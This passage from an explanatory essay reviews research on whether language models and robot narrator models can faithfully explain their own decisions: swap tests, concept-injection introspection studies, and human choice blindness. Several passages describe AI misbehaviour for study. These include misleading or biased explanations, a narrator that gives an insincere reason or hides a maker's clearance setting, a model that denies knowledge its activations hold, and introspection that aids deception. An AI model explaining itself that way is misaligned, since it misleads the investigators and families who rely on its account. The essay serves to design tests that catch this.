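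Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong forecast. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Across all the data, however, misleading explanations were not especially common when sex or race changed. In the income questions, for instance, they were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues therefore think that most of the failures reflect difficulty in describing the decision, not an attempt to hide bias.

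Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, this ability came from special training, and the model may have made its predictions by running the same calculation again. If so, it could know what it would do without having any description of why.

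### Planting a concept to see whether the model reports it

A stricter test gives the model an internal state that the experimenters already know. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Lindsey added the pattern for a word such as "dust" to a model's activations, as in the steering experiments on robots. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

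Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the details models add, such as how the injected thought felt, may be made up.

Later studies repeated the test on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability inside Gemma 3 27B. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, gave the same model images as well as text, which makes their study the closest to a robot's situation.

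| Study and model | Noticed the injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
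| The same, with its tendency to refuse suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, blank image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 in 972 |
| The same, with an unrelated object in view | 15.3% | 2.7% | not given separately |

The studies used different layers, strengths and scoring rules, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The gap between noticing an injection and naming its concept is more informative. When Qwen3-235B noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without reliably identifying it. The models then fill in a common, concrete word. A robot that worked this way might register that its decision in the corridor was odd and then give the most ordinary reason available, such as a trolley.

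Some apparent successes occur because an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this tendency accounted for the whole effect in small models, while Lindsey found no such tendency in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found something in between. At one setting, Qwen3-235B reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often.

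Singh and colleagues object that even genuine detection may not be introspection. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt instead of by changing its activations. Four models often reported these as injections, although the instructions explained the difference. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, wherever it came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspection if the model's report depends on that state, arises internally and is not just a direct translation of the state into words.

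For an investigator, the confusion that Singh and colleagues found matters more than the name. If a model can't distinguish an altered state from a suggestive prompt, a leading question might also affect its account. For example, asking "Did you go left to make room for the resident?" could lead the robot to mention the resident even if the resident played no part in the decision.

The results with images are even more discouraging for robots. Of the six models tested, only Gemma 3 27B named concepts clearly better when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. One of the other models did not follow the second question, so its results could not be compared. A visible object nearly eliminated Gemma's correct reports, and a robot's camera almost always has an object in view.

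The model also confused injected concepts with what was in the picture. Given a blank image, it listed the injected concept as visible in 23% of trials at the strength used in the table, and in 51% at double that strength. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded the instructions, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures even though they had injected nothing, such as "loyalty" for a dog. A robot with the same weakness might report an obstacle that its network had represented but its camera had never captured.

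These tests also assume that the model still has access to the state it is reporting on. A language model in a continuing conversation can draw on activations from earlier text. A narrator model that starts up after the collision and reads a log has no access to the activations behind the decision. If the robot computes its movements in a separate network, called an action expert, its language model can't access that network's activations unless engineers feed them back to it.

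### People who give mistaken reasons

People make comparable mistakes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The position of the stockings strongly affected the choice, but shoppers explained it by the quality of the pair they had picked. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of these exchanges and explained a choice they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had.

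The participants gave their reasons sincerely. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about what causes behaviour, so an onlooker would give much the same reasons. This fits well with the swap test, in which outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own. Lederman and Mahowald draw the same comparison for models that notice an injection and then guess its content.

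One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness more directly. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident, so it did better than most people in the photograph experiment. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have drawn on its earlier activations, and altering them was enough to produce a false claim of intention.

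The analogy is limited. The shoppers made the choices they explained, but a robot's narrator may be more like a bystander speaking in the first person. Engineers can also save a robot's state and rerun the decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a shopper, so they have less need to rely on the robot's own account. The human experiments used situations where people were likely to get their reasons wrong, so they do not show that people never know their reasons. Similarly, an invented email address does not show that a narrator with good records will invent a reason.

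### Sincerity, self-knowledge and neutrality

A sincere person states what they believe. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, but software can be called sincere in a weaker sense if its answer agrees with the information it uses elsewhere. By that standard, a narrator that read "left path quicker" in the log and answered "I was giving the resident room" would be insincere.

A narrator that saw only the camera images could sincerely answer that the trolley made the robot turn left, because everything available to it supports that answer, but it would have no knowledge of the decision. Better self-knowledge would not make it sincere. A narrator with full access to the planner would be best able to leave out the clearance setting, and Lindsey notes that introspective ability might help a model deceive people.

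An answer can also be sincere and well informed without being neutral, for example if the narrator has instructions to tell residents' families only about the travel times. Tests of introspection cannot detect this, because they check whether a report matches an internal state, not which of several matching reports the narrator chooses.

### What it would take to answer "I do not know why"

Sometimes the right answer is that the robot has no information about why it acted as it did. If a network controls the care robot and nobody has traced what determines its distance from the wall, any specific reason the robot gives for that distance would be a guess.

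Engineers can easily make a robot output "I do not know why", but that answer is informative only if it depends on the information available to the robot. They could test whether it does with 200 staged decisions. In 100 of them, the narrator would receive records that identify a cause, which the engineers had confirmed by replaying the run. In the other 100, the engineers would remove those records. A good narrator would say it did not know in nearly all of the second group and very few of the first. A robot that always gave that answer would be right in half of the cases, but its answers would be uninformative.

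The software would also need to distinguish between having no record of an action and having a record that the robot wasn't trained for it. In the wheelchair study, if an action was on neither the list of available actions nor the list of blocked ones, the software assumed that the robot had no training for it and gave that as the reason. This will usually be correct. But if someone had left the action off the lists by mistake, the user would hear the same confident answer, when "I have no record of that action" would have been accurate.

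Training can also make a model claim ignorance by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found features in Gemma that produce "no" by default when someone asks about injected thoughts, and other features that detect an injection and suppress the first set. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied any injection, even when its activations contained clear signs of one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model may therefore deny knowing something that its network contains, so an investigator should check the activations before accepting "I do not know" from a learned policy.

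Finally, a robot's claim that it does not know why it acted can favour somebody. A maker could have the narrator answer "I do not know why" whenever the clearance setting contributed to an accident. Engineers can check for this with the swap test for neutrality. If the robot gives the reason when the care home chose the setting, it should also give the reason when the maker chose it.
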